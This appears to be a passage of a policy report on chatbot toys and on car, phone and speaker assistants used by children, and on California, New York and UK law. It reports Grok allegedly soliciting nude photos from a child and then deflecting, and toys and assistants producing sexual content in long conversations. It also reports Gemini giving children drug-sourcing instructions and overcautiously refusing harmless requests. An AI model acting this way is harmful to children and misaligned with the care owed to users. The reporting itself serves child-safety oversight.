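Most of the toys in these tests probably qualify. Kumma introduced itself as the user's best AI friend, and Miko 3's packaging contained a card addressed to the child as "best buddy". The last condition is open to argument, though. If a robot forgets a child's favorite color within seconds, its maker could claim that it can't sustain a relationship. But a child may feel attached to a toy that remembers nothing, and the law doesn't mention memory. It doesn't mention language models either, so a scripted toy that remembered its owner, as Hello Barbie did, might also count.

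Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These remedies also come from SB 243. Buying a prohibited toy might itself count as an injury, but a court would have to decide that.

The bill's age limit fell from 18 to 16 late in the legislative process. By March 25, an amendment had widened the definition to products for children under 18, according to Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026). The limit was still 18 when the Assembly committee considered the bill in June, and opponents were still criticizing that version in late August. Legislators approved the final text, with the lower limit, on August 31. Padilla's press release about the vote gives the limit as 16 in two places and 18 in another.

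The June version covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for play. The final version also covers products marketed for play, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the ban with an age label. Common Sense Media found toys labeled for ages 13 and up whose advertisements featured children aged 3 to 8. Even a label of 16 and up wouldn't protect a company that advertised its toy this way.

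### The case for a pause

Senator Padilla's office argues that California already protects children from choking hazards and toxic substances in toys, and that the state needs time to write similar protections for chatbots. This is a fair description of the gap in California's rules, and Europe's toy safety rules have the same gap.

Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, argues that young children tend to see conversational AI as knowledgeable and may follow its advice even when it is wrong. A fact sheet on the group's website adds that a single flaw could affect millions of children at once, and that an update can change a toy after parents have bought it. However, updates can also fix a flaw in every toy.

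The American Academy of Pediatrics in California is more concerned about attachment than about bad answers. It argues that children learn social skills from people and imaginative play, and that companion chatbots imitate emotional relationships that young children may not recognize as artificial. If this is right, a toy that filters out every bad answer could still do harm. The evidence is mostly indirect. The pediatricians cite a survey in which 33% of young people used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, but the figure comes from a commentary about adolescents, not small children. Younger children may well be more vulnerable, though that hasn't been established for these toys.

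### The case against it

The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objects that the ban treats a toy with content filters and parental controls the same as one with no safeguards, so companies have no reason to compete on safety. A company can still sell talking toys that don't act as companions, and the pediatricians stressed that the bill allows ordinary interactive toys. But the objection holds for a company that has built a safe companion toy, because the law gives it no way to prove the toy is safe and resume selling it.

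Reason Foundation also predicts that lawmakers will be no closer to workable rules when the ban ends. The law does little to address that concern, since it doesn't fund research, order a study or require any agency to write standards. In *New Study of AI Toys Highlights Need for Padilla's Proposed Moratorium*, from his office, Senator Padilla described a pause lasting until manufacturers had worked out the dangers, but the law ends the ban on a fixed date regardless. California may be able to borrow from Europe, where the duties for high-risk AI in toys are due to begin in August 2028.

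Hinduja (2026), who studies how young people use technology, expects a ban to leave researchers knowing as little in 2031 as they do now. In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Hinduja also cites Kumma as evidence that public scrutiny works, though Alilo's bunny is an obvious counterexample. Researchers can still study toys that families already own, or work in states without a ban. But SB 867 has no exception for research, so a California university that built a chatbot bear to study how children play with it might, on a literal reading, be manufacturing a prohibited toy.

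The California Retailers Association asked lawmakers to hold shops liable only if they knew that a product broke the law. The final text doesn't include this condition, which seems harsh on a small shop that relied on a supplier's description. However, a knowledge requirement could have given shops a reason not to look closely, as COPPA does for companies with a general audience. A rule that protected retailers who made reasonable checks would have avoided both problems.

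The Civil Justice Association of California warned that the June definition of a toy was vague and would invite lawsuits. Reason magazine warned that it might cover tutoring tools and learning platforms. Legislators partly addressed these objections by lowering the age limit and restricting the ban to physical products, so a tutoring app is now clearly exempt. A tutoring robot that plays games with children is still borderline. The age limit is also still higher than the 14 used in EU and American toy safety rules.

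The Toy Association, the industry's main trade group, was less openly hostile than these critics and does not appear on the committee's June list of opponents. Its *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) describes its work with an industry coalition on two other California bills, which would regulate companion chatbots in every kind of product.

The tests give California good reason to keep toys like the GoLabs panda out of shops, but they don't show that every toy with a chatbot is dangerous. The ban would have fit the evidence better if it had let a toy return to sale after passing an agreed test that included long conversations. But no such test existed when the legislature voted, and waiting for one would have left toys like Alilo's bunny on sale.

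### New York and Amazon follow

New York has gone further than California in some respects. On November 24, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban on making and distributing toys that let children talk to AI chatbots. Violators face penalties of up to $15,000 per day for each violation (Giella, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*, 2026). The ban takes effect 90 days after signing (Slashdot, *New York Bans AI Toys For 5 Years*, 2026), in late February 2027. By the Toy Association's count, at least ten other states passed broader laws on companion chatbots or similar AI in the first five months of 2026, but those laws are not toy bans.

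Retailers acted before the bans took effect. On November 23, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys. They had found more than 50 of these toys on Amazon's US site. Many were promoted for children as young as 3, though their listings gave an age range of 16 to 18.

By early December, Amazon had removed toys from Miko, Curio, GoLabs, Alilo and several other companies, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Brands must now get approval before they sell AI toys on Amazon and meet additional safety and privacy requirements (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Fairplay complained that it was unclear how the approval process would work. Amazon's decision affects families in every state, but the company can reverse it at any time. eBay had not followed by December 2, according to Tangermann.

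### The speaker beside the toy box

Suppose a talking bear and a kitchen speaker send a nine-year-old's question to the same language model. From January, the bear's maker can't sell it in California, but the speaker's maker can still sell the speaker because it doesn't design, market or manufacture the device for children's play. The same is true of a phone or a car. The Assembly committee noted that general-purpose models such as Gemini and ChatGPT can themselves be companion chatbots, so whether the suspension applies depends on the product that uses the model.

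A children's edition of a speaker is harder to classify. Its maker clearly markets it to children, but a court would have to decide whether listening to stories and asking for jokes is "use in play", and then whether the assistant inside counts as a companion chatbot.

Some toy makers could also try to separate the toy from the chatbot. In both Kumma and Curio's rocket, the electronics sit in a speaker zipped inside the plush. A company might sell an ordinary stuffed animal to children and a small talking speaker to adults, and leave parents to put the speaker inside the animal. A court would probably treat the two as one toy if the company advertised them together, but that is less certain if it didn't.

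The ban could lead some children to assistants with weaker protections. PIRG found that some toy companies had made their products more suitable for children than chatbots for adults, though the guardrails were uneven. A parent who can't buy a talking bear may let a child chat with an assistant on a phone instead. The phone isn't sold as a best friend, but its assistant might lack the filters that a toy maker had added. The ban hasn't started yet, so it is too early to know how many families will do this.

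## What happens when children use assistants in cars, phones and home speakers?

A child who can't have a talking bear can still talk to the assistant in the family car, on a parent's phone or on a kitchen speaker. Most of these assistants have some kind of child setting, but it usually has no effect until a parent turns it on or signs the child in. The best-known failure happened in a car where nobody had done either.

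### The incident in Toronto

In October 2025, Farah Nasser, a Toronto journalist, was driving home from school with her 12-year-old son, her 10-year-old daughter and the daughter's friend. A software update had recently added Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to the family's Tesla. Accardi reports in *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids* that Grok seemed harmless at first. The boy asked how much sugar was in his sister's dessert and got a normal answer.

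He then switched Grok to a voice called Gork, which the menu described as a "lazy male", and the children began debating whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was the better soccer player. Nasser says the assistant suddenly asked her son to send it nude photos.

The car's adult-content setting, labeled NSFW ("not safe for work"), and its kids mode were both off. Nasser also told BroBible (*‘WARNING Parents’*) that Grok wasn't in its "spicy" or "unhinged" mode. She objected to the menu's description of Gork, because a label like "R-rated" would have kept her son from choosing that voice.

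Nobody recorded this exchange, but after parking in her garage, Nasser sent the children inside and filmed herself asking Grok about it. Daily Hive's *Canadian journalist calls out Grok AI chatbot for NSFW request to her kids* describes the video. Grok called her a weirdo, blamed its "evil twin", made a homophobic remark about soccer and suggested getting drunk and rating strangers. When she asked what it had earlier wanted her to send, it replied, "A nude, probably," and gave a sexual reason for the request. When she told it that it had been talking to a 10-year-old, it denied this and joked that it might have meant a newt.

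The video is weaker evidence of the first exchange than it seems. Grok could recall that exchange only if the software had sent it the earlier text again, and the video doesn't establish that it did. Nasser also told Grok in her question that it had asked her to send something, so its answer could have been a guess that fit Gork's crude humor. In the video she refers to a 10-year-old, but in later reports Grok was speaking to her 12-year-old son. CBC, which interviewed her, could not verify the conversation in the car, according to MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes*.

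But the video does show a second failure. Grok made sexual jokes with the adult-content setting still off, if Nasser's account is right, and it kept joking after she said that a child had been using it.

Tesla did not respond to CBC. xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies." Under xAI's terms, Grok is not directed to children under 13, and teenagers need a parent's permission. Those terms mean little in a car, because a passenger can use Grok without seeing them. According to Tesla's *Grok*, users need no account or subscription and can talk to the assistant in a guest mode.

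Tesla also says that xAI processes the conversations and that they remain anonymous to Tesla, with no link to the driver or vehicle. That is good for privacy, but it also means Tesla probably couldn't look up a conversation like this one to check a parent's complaint.

### What Tesla has changed since

Tesla began offering Grok in Britain and the rest of Europe in February 2026. The Independent's *Tesla rolls out Grok AI assistant to UK and Europe* lists two modes for children, Story Time and Trivia Game. Tesla labels other modes, including Unhinged, Sexy and Romantic, as for adults.

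Wiltshire (2026) tried them a month later for the review *Tesla’s Grok is the best AI assistant I’ve ever used*, and found that Grok starts in a practical Assistant mode and that the children's modes worked reasonably well for keeping young passengers occupied. In Sexy mode, it described explicit acts without encouragement, but stopped fairly quickly when it began moving toward darker material. Wiltshire mentions no age check. One of the voices was a comic character meant to sound stoned, which may well be Gork.

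In May 2026 Tesla added parental controls that let a parent block the car's web browser, video apps and games, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.20* (2026). Grok, the car's AI assistant, isn't on that list, and the August release notes reproduced in Teslascope's *Update Rollout* don't add it. A parent can therefore use these controls to stop a child from opening a website on the car's screen, but not from choosing Grok's Unhinged personality.

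Tesla users originally had to open Grok on the touchscreen or hold down a button on the steering wheel. This spring Tesla added an optional wake phrase, "Hey Grok". If a parent has turned it on in the settings, a child in the back seat can start a conversation without touching anything.

### Does a kids mode work when it is on?

Nobody in the Toronto car had turned on the kids mode, so the incident doesn't show whether it would have helped. The closest evidence comes from tests of Grok outside the car. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Common Sense Media tested Grok's app, website and account on the social network X, using test accounts for ages 13 to 17. The testers used free and paid plans, with Kids Mode on and off, and avoided tricks that most teenagers wouldn't know.

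Kids Mode in the Grok app is off by default, but once it is on, a parent can lock it with a PIN, according to Internet Matters, a British online safety group. Common Sense Media found that the mode still let through a lot of harmful material. With the mode on and the age set to 14, Grok told a cruel joke about obese people and used language that minimized sexual assault. It also produced sexualized images.

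Long conversations were a particular problem. The app offers under-18s one companion character, a red panda called Good Rudi. After prolonged use, Good Rudi began to answer in the adult companions' voices and produce explicit sexual content. PIRG had seen a similar decline in the Kumma bear, which ran on other companies' models.

Grok also kept treating testers as adults after they talked about classes, parents and being underage. It occasionally asked whether a user was 18, but a false answer was enough to continue. This matters on a shared device, where a child's own words may be the only sign that a child is using it.

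These results don't apply directly to a Tesla. The testers didn't use the car's version, which doesn't generate images, and they didn't pose as children under 13. But the children's modes in the car have the same names as the voice modes that the app gives to under-18s, so they could plausibly have the same weaknesses. Common Sense Media's report also lists only failures and doesn't count the times when Kids Mode worked.

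### Gemini in the car

Google is more open than Tesla about the risk to children. It warns on its help page for cars with Gemini built in that the filters "aren't perfect", that some responses may not suit children in the vehicle, and that using Gemini while children are in the car is "at your own risk".

Many drivers instead get Gemini through Android Auto, which connects their phone to the car's screen. Google's *Chat with Gemini in your car* says that Gemini is then available to anyone in the vehicle, including children, who may hear content inappropriate for their age. It advises adults to remind children that Gemini is a tool, not a person.

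These notices give fair warning, but only to the families who find them. The notice for built-in Gemini describes only one control, turning the assistant off in the settings while the car is parked. A parent who uses Gemini for directions on the school run must accept the risk or give up the assistant. Unlike Tesla's menu, neither notice describes a mode for children.

Carmakers expect children to be present. GM (2026) announced in April that about 4 million of its vehicles in the United States could receive Gemini. Owners have to opt in, and a footnote reads "18+". Yet GM's sample requests include a road trip playlist that suits both the driver and the kids, and a podcast while waiting in the carpool line. An age limit can restrict who opts in, but not who speaks to the assistant once it is running.

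### A child's own account on a phone

On phones, Google has built a version of Gemini for younger children. In an April 2025 email quoted by 9to5Google (2025), the company suggested to parents that children could use Gemini for homework, questions and stories. It also asked parents to show their children how to double-check answers and warned that the filters might miss things.

A child under 13 needs a supervised account to use Gemini, and a parent creates and controls that account. Gemini stays off until the parent turns it on in Google's Family Link app. Google emails the parent when the child first uses Gemini. Children with supervised accounts can't get the Gemini app in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

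Everyone who uses the Gemini app gets filters against violence, sexually explicit material and harassment. Minors who sign in with their own accounts get more filters, which Google says are meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person, claiming to have human emotions or playing a harmful character. Children under 13 can't use "Hey Google" or Voice Match with the app. They can still speak to it, and Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* objects that parents can't turn voice input off.

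Common Sense Media tested this version with accounts that identified the user as a child. It praised Gemini for telling children clearly that it is a computer and not a friend, and for refusing to role-play. It also noted that Google doesn't train its AI on these children's conversations. But the testers easily got harmful answers without trying to trick the system. Gemini gave child accounts detailed sexual descriptions and specific instructions for getting marijuana, ecstasy, LSD and the prescription stimulant Adderall.

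The filters were erratic, and at times they were also too strict. Gemini wouldn't say where to get caffeine or write a story about a monster chasing a girl. But after refusing to describe a fatal injury graphically, it offered to focus on the sensory details instead and produced the description when the tester accepted.

Many of the answers were too difficult for their audience. The average reading level was between 10th and 11th grade, and only a quarter of the answers were below an 8th-grade level. Google knows a supervised child's age, but Gemini answered a 5-year-old and a 12-year-old the same way. A child could ask for simpler language, but had to ask again in the next conversation.

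The testers found a more serious problem with memory. Gemini gave out information about dangerous medicines and household chemicals even when the user had talked about self-harm earlier in the same chat. Common Sense Media attributes this to Gemini losing track of what a child has said. But that can't fully explain it, since Gemini could retain a request for simpler language throughout a conversation. It may have had the earlier messages and failed to connect them. In either case, poor memory has a drawback as well as a benefit, because an assistant that doesn't retain what a child said may miss signs that the child needs help.

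Common Sense Media advises that children under 5 not use chatbots and that those aged 6 to 12 use Gemini only with close supervision. The examples are serious enough to justify that caution. But, as in the toy tests, adults chose the questions, and the assessment doesn't report how often the answers were harmful.

### A parent's phone

A nine-year-old who uses a parent's unlocked phone gets none of the protections that depend on the child's own account. The general filters still apply, but the extra ones for minors don't. The parent gets no email about first use, because the parent has already used Gemini on that account. The child may not need the phone to be unlocked, since Gemini can respond from a locked screen if the owner has allowed it.

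Common Sense Media thinks that the children's version of Gemini is essentially the adult one with some extra safety features. If so, a child who switches to a parent's phone loses fairly little protection against bad answers. The added filters do seem to prevent some things, such as Gemini posing as a friend, and a borrowed phone might make the most difference there. Asking the same questions on a child's account and an adult's would be a fairly easy way to find out how much worse the adult version's answers are for children.

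A ten-year-old in Britain can't use the Gemini app on a supervised account, so a child there who wants to use it has to borrow someone else's account or lie about their age. Google's regional limits keep a flawed product away from British children, but those who use it anyway do so without the filters designed for them.

### Gemini on the kitchen speaker

On home speakers, by contrast, a child gets access without a separate step when the household upgrades to Gemini for Home. The child's protection is triggered by voice recognition, which Google disables for under-13s in the phone app.

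Households can choose among three filter settings, and the result depends on whether each person has enrolled their voice through Voice Match. The table follows Google's published rules.

| Who is speaking | "Allow all responses" | "Filter responses for guests" | "Filter responses for everyone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child with Voice Match | Filtered | Filtered | Filtered |
| Child without Voice Match | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered |
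| Visiting classmate | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered |
| Adult with Voice Match | Unfiltered | Unfiltered | Filtered |
| Adult without Voice Match | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered |

The middle setting is the best compromise for most families. It treats an unknown voice as a child's, so most of its mistakes affect adults, who can fix them by enrolling their voices. It still fails if the speaker mistakes a child for an enrolled parent. Google lets families choose a setting during setup or later in the Google Home app, but doesn't state in its instructions which one applies if they never choose. The default matters a lot because many people never change it.

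The filters are available only in some countries and languages, and parental controls work properly only if the devices are up to date and each child is a member of the household in Google's app. Google says filtered answers are "typically" sensitive to explicit content and graphic violence, but it still tells parents to supervise children.

A child can lose this protection without a parent deciding to remove it. In its instructions for speakers with Google Assistant, the older system, Google warns that removing a child's Voice Match may open up content the speaker would otherwise restrict, and says that children can unlink their voices themselves. If that is still possible after the upgrade, a nine-year-old in a household that allows all responses could switch off their own filter.

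The older Assistant also had a stricter option that let parents limit it to basic requests, such as weather and math, and to family-friendly answers, such as definitions from a children's dictionary. This option allowed only kinds of answers approved in advance. Gemini's filter has to catch bad answers among everything a language model might generate, which is much harder. Gemini is far more capable, but parents can be less sure of what it will tell their children.

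### Alexa+ with and without a child's profile

Amazon relies more on its separate children's mode. The children's edition of the Echo comes with that mode turned on, and a parent must log in to an Amazon account to switch it off. On an ordinary Echo, a parent has to set the mode up in the Alexa app, and some older models can't run the mode's new AI features, Magid reports.

On Amazon's speaker, parents can add profiles for children aged 2 to 12, set daily time limits, pause the device and review what a child has done. A 14-year-old seems to be too old for one of these profiles, but would get filtered answers from Google's speaker if their voice were enrolled.

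In children's mode, Alexa+ can refuse a subject as well as simplify it. When Magid asked about birth control, the children's Echo said the topic was best discussed with a trusted grown-up, while the ordinary Echo gave a detailed, medically accurate explanation. Referring the child to a grown-up is sensible for a six-year-old, though perhaps not for a 12-year-old who has nobody to ask.

Magid's questions were direct and plainly worded, so they should be easy to filter. They don't show how Alexa+ would handle a vague question, a long conversation or a child who asks again after a refusal. The AI toys and Grok did worst in those situations.

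### How often does this happen?

These sources show that assistants give children harmful answers, in some cases even with a child setting on, but none of them measures how often this happens.

The Toronto case appears in a public database of AI incidents, in the OECD entry *Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto*. The database can't show how often such incidents happen, because it follows news coverage. A child whose mother is a journalist with a large audience is far more likely to be included than one who never mentions what the assistant said. The entry's machine-written text also presents the harm as established, although CBC could not verify the conversation.

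Common Sense Media came closer when it surveyed 9- to 17-year-olds and asked those who used chatbots about inappropriate replies. But it counted children rather than conversations, and it didn't separate shared devices from a child's own phone. The results also depend on what children remembered and were willing to report.

Calculating a real rate would require knowing how many conversations children had with an assistant and how many of those went wrong. Google and Amazon could sample conversations from children's profiles, but that would leave out children without profiles, who are the most likely to get unfiltered answers. Researchers could fill this gap by recording families who agree to take part, though they would need many families to observe a rare event.

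A hypothetical example shows why one incident reveals so little. Suppose a child talks to Gemini once a week in a tenth of the 4 million GM vehicles eligible for it, and one conversation in 10,000 goes badly. There would be 40 bad conversations a week, but a parent could use the assistant for years without hearing one, and the public would learn only of those that somebody noticed and reported.

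## Which laws protect a child who uses an assistant made for adults?

If a company sells an assistant to the general public, COPPA usually imposes duties on the company only if it knows a child is using the assistant. Britain, California and the European Union have rules that depend on other criteria, such as whether children are likely to use a service or what a chatbot can do. Because these rules don't depend on marketing to children, they could cover assistants in the kitchen speaker, the parent's phone and the family car.

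### How Britain decides that children are likely to use a service

The Age Appropriate Design Code, better known as the Children's Code, sets standards for online services that use the personal data of people under 18. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wrote it for services that children are likely to access, including those meant for adults.

According to the ICO's *'Likely to be accessed' by children*, the Code applies to a service once more than an insignificant number of children use it, even if they aren't a large share of its users. To judge this, a company should consider its own data on users' ages, outside research, complaints from parents, its advertising and whether children use similar services. It can't avoid the Code by setting a minimum age in its terms or asking users how old they are.

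The ICO illustrates the test with two imaginary dating sites. The Code applies to a site with about two million monthly users, of whom more than 50,000 are aged 15 to 17. It doesn't apply to a site for people over 50 that has 200,000 users and probably fewer than 20 children a month. The ICO warns companies not to treat these figures as benchmarks, but the Code would surely apply to a home speaker. Many American parents say their young children use voice assistants, and British families are probably similar enough that a significant number of their children do too.

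The ICO expects a company to assess whether children use its service and to record the reasons for its conclusion. A company that skips this step risks breaking data protection law. If children are likely to use the service, the company can either apply the Code's standards to all users, in proportion to the risk, or use effective age checks to keep children out.

### A speaker that suits the visiting classmate

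One of the Code's standards covers products that people of different ages share. The ICO's *Connected toys and devices* gives a home speaker as an example, alongside a talking teddy bear, and notes that visitors may use the speaker too. It recommends making the default service suitable for all children and offering regular users profiles so that adults can get the full service.

Google's "Filter responses for guests" setting follows this design closely, but "Allow all responses" leaves the nine-year-old's visiting classmate without a filter. So whether Google's speaker meets the standard may depend on which setting is the default. An ordinary Echo fits the standard less well because, outside its children's mode, Alexa treats anyone who talks to it as an adult.

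The standard also calls for a clear sign, such as a light, that a device is recording, and an easy way to turn listening off. The company shouldn't collect personal data while the device is only waiting for its wake word.

It is less clear that an unsuitable answer would break the Code, which concerns personal data. The ICO could argue that a speaker uses a recording of the child to produce its answer, and that the default "service", not just its privacy settings, must suit children. But if an assistant describes Hitler's crimes too graphically, the company hasn't obviously misused the child's data. The Code therefore protects children better from an assistant's data risks than from its conversation risks.

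### The phone and the car under the Children's Code

The Code covers apps, so it applies to Gemini on a phone if enough children use it. But Google could correctly check the age of every account holder and still treat a nine-year-old on a borrowed phone as an adult, because the account belongs to an adult. Default settings for guests work on a kitchen speaker, but few people would want their own phone to treat them as a guest.

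The ICO's recent guidance on smart devices is a little misleading when applied to the car. *How do we ensure accountability in IoT products?* expressly lists a smart speaker "aimed at the general population" among the products that should follow the Code. But the finished guidance, published in June, leaves out connected vehicles, according to the ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026).

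That limits the guidance but not the Code, which applies to online services that companies normally provide for payment, at a distance and at a user's individual request. An assistant in a car seems to fit that description. A carmaker could still argue that hardly any children use it, and nobody has published good figures. However, Google warns parents that children in the vehicle can use Gemini, and GM suggests asking it for a playlist that suits the kids. Either company would have trouble convincing the ICO that it hadn't expected children to use the assistant.

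### Fines, but not over a device

The Code isn't a law that a company can break directly. But a company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it uses children's data fairly and lawfully, according to the ICO's *Using children's information*.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now requires online services that children are likely to access to consider, when designing their data safeguards, how to give children greater protection. The ICO says a company that follows the Code will probably meet this duty, which took effect on February 5, 2026, according to CMS's *UK data protection*. All of the act's data protection changes were in force by August, as *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* notes.

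The ICO has also begun to issue fines. In February 2026 it fined MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590. In the ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children’s privacy failures* (2026), Information Commissioner John Edwards said the company had let children use the site for years without effective age checks.

Later that month, the ICO fined Reddit a much larger sum, £14.47 million. Reddit's terms barred children under 13, but until July 2025 the company did nothing to check users' ages. According to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026), Reddit therefore had no lawful basis for using the data of children under 13. It also hadn't assessed the risks to children before January 2025. Reddit has appealed. Kennedys' *What the ICO's decision to fine Reddit means for children's privacy* concludes that the ICO won't accept "adult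 services" as a defense if children are realistically likely to use a platform.

Grok in British Teslas looks open to the same criticism. xAI's terms also exclude children under 13, and passengers can use Grok without an account. Data protection law doesn't cover data that can't identify anyone, but it would be hard for Tesla to argue that a recording is anonymous when a child gives their name and school in it. Tesla's promise also concerns only what Tesla can see, not what xAI can.

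These fines concerned platforms with user accounts, not a speaker or an assistant. The ICO's next target among household devices is the connected television.

### Britain's online safety law and chatbots

The Online Safety Act 2023 deals more directly with harmful content, but Parliament wrote it for search engines and for services where users share material with each other. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains that stand-alone chatbots don't clearly belong to either group.

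An assistant that searches the web may already be covered. The communications regulator, Ofcom, said in November 2024 that a generative AI tool counts as a search service if it searches more than one website. Search services that children are likely to use must reduce the risk of children encountering harmful material. On this view, the duties could apply when a smart speaker looks up an answer but not when its language model generates one without searching, and a child couldn't tell which had happened.

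The gap became a political problem when people used Grok to make sexualized images of women and children. Ofcom admitted it lacked the power to deal with the chatbot, according to Tech Policy Press's *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. The government promised to act, and the Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29, 2026.

According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, that act lets the government make regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content. It doesn't itself impose a full set of duties on chatbots. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects ministers to use such powers to amend the Online Safety Act.

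Clyde & Co also reports that the act made it a crime to supply chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, but this is doubtful. The House of Lords voted for such an offense in March, but RPC, in *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, expected the government to oppose it. The new offenses described in Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* concern AI that generates intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

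The government's power covers any internet service "capable" of generating AI content, which could include a speaker, a phone or a car. The peer who quoted this wording in the Lords debate complained that the power dealt only with illegal harms (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). Rules about illegal content wouldn't stop an assistant from describing a war graphically to a nine-year-old or explaining where to find matches, because neither is illegal.

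### California's exclusion for speakers

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as the state's toy ban does. A company that offers one must have a protocol for users who talk about suicide or self-harm, and this protects a child even if the company thinks the child is an adult. Other duties, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, apply only to users the company knows are minors.

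The law excludes some speakers. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a product qualifies for this exclusion only if it:

- is a stand-alone consumer electronic device
- works as a speaker, a voice command interface and a virtual assistant
- "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions"
- doesn't generate output that is likely to cause an emotional response

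Summaries of the law often leave out the last two conditions. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, for instance, describes stand-alone voice devices as simply not covered. That was a fair summary for speakers that set timers and read out the weather, but it is unreliable for speakers with a language model.

Memory matters most for the third condition. If a child tells a speaker about a fight with a friend and the speaker asks about it the next day, its maker can hardly claim that it doesn't sustain a relationship. Remembering a shopping list or a favorite radio station is a weaker case, because few people would call that a relationship. Amazon advertises that Alexa+ remembers what people tell it.

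The law could still cause trouble for a speaker whose memory is erased every night, because it doesn't define "interaction". If each question and answer counts as one, a single long conversation contains many. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum says it is similarly open to argument when a relationship is "sustained", and it expects continuing uncertainty for general-purpose systems.

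If read literally, the fourth condition would almost eliminate the exclusion, because bedtime stories and jokes are meant to cause an emotional response. Even the old Alexa told jokes, so a court would probably look for a narrower meaning, such as output that makes the user feel attached to the assistant.

A speaker that only carries out commands qualifies for the exclusion, but one with a language model and a memory of personal conversations probably doesn't. A speaker with a language model but no lasting memory might or might not qualify. A company could therefore strengthen its claim to the exclusion by turning memory off for everyone. That might make children less attached to the speaker, but the company could also argue that it doesn't need a self-harm protocol.

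### Can a phone or a car be a companion chatbot?

The speaker exclusion is hard to apply to phones and cars. A car's assistant is part of a vehicle rather than a stand-alone device, and a phone does far more than work as a speaker. The same assistant could therefore be exempt on a kitchen speaker but covered in a car.

If no exclusion applies, whether the law covers an assistant depends on the main definition, and lawyers disagree about how broad that definition is. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* describes the law's focus as narrow and cites the list of exclusions as evidence. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that companies face a substantial risk if their chatbots do more than customer service, operations or technical support.

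The broader reading seems better, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its maker intended. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) argues that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, if they can recall a user's past interactions and meet social needs when prompted. In 2025, before SB 243 passed, Boykin, of the trade group TechNet, objected that the definition would include tools like Gemini, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns*.

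Gemini on a parent's phone is therefore probably a companion chatbot if it remembers earlier conversations. Grok in a Tesla is likely one too, since Tesla offers a Romantic mode, though Grok may not remember anything from one trip to the next if a guest uses it without an account. An assistant that only finds routes and adjusts the heating isn't a companion chatbot.

### What Adam's Law adds

On September 10, 2026, California enacted a stronger law, SB 1119, for companion chatbots that children use. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

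The name supports a broad reading. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, so a definition that excluded such assistants would leave out the product that led to the law. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. It can't wait until it happens to learn that a user is a minor. This removes most of the advantage that COPPA gives a company that doesn't check. From July 1, 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, a company that allows children must:

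- turn off memory of earlier conversations and push notifications, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes these settings
- take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to have feelings, expressing romantic interest, flattering the child excessively or discouraging breaks
- refer a child in crisis to help and, if there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, either alert a linked parent or offer direct access to a crisis line
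- remind children periodically that they are dealing with AI
- assess and reduce the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot

The company also must not sell children's data or use what children say about themselves to target advertising. It must have an independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later, and then every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

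Some of these duties cover failures testers have already found. Miko 3 said it would be very sad if a child left, and a chatbot that said this would be claiming an emotion. The time limits address the way safeguards weaken in long conversations, but they are probably too long. PIRG's longest sessions with the Kumma bear lasted an hour, so the bear became sexually explicit within the time Adam's Law allows.

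The law protects children less from answers that only give information. It requires measures against *encouraging* a child to take drugs, but Gemini's instructions for getting LSD might not count as encouragement. The company would then have to rely on its risk assessment, which must cover foreseeable physical harm, to identify such answers.

Adam's Law removes SB 243's duties toward known minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start six months later. As written, SB 243 will apparently no longer require break reminders or measures against sexual content for a known child during those six months. The self-harm protocol stays in place.

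Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can also sue over actual harm, though a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers made it less prescriptive, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Another group objected to the cost for startups. The later exemption from audits for smaller companies partly addresses that concern, but it could also let a small company with a risky chatbot avoid an independent check for five years.

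### What a carmaker would have to do

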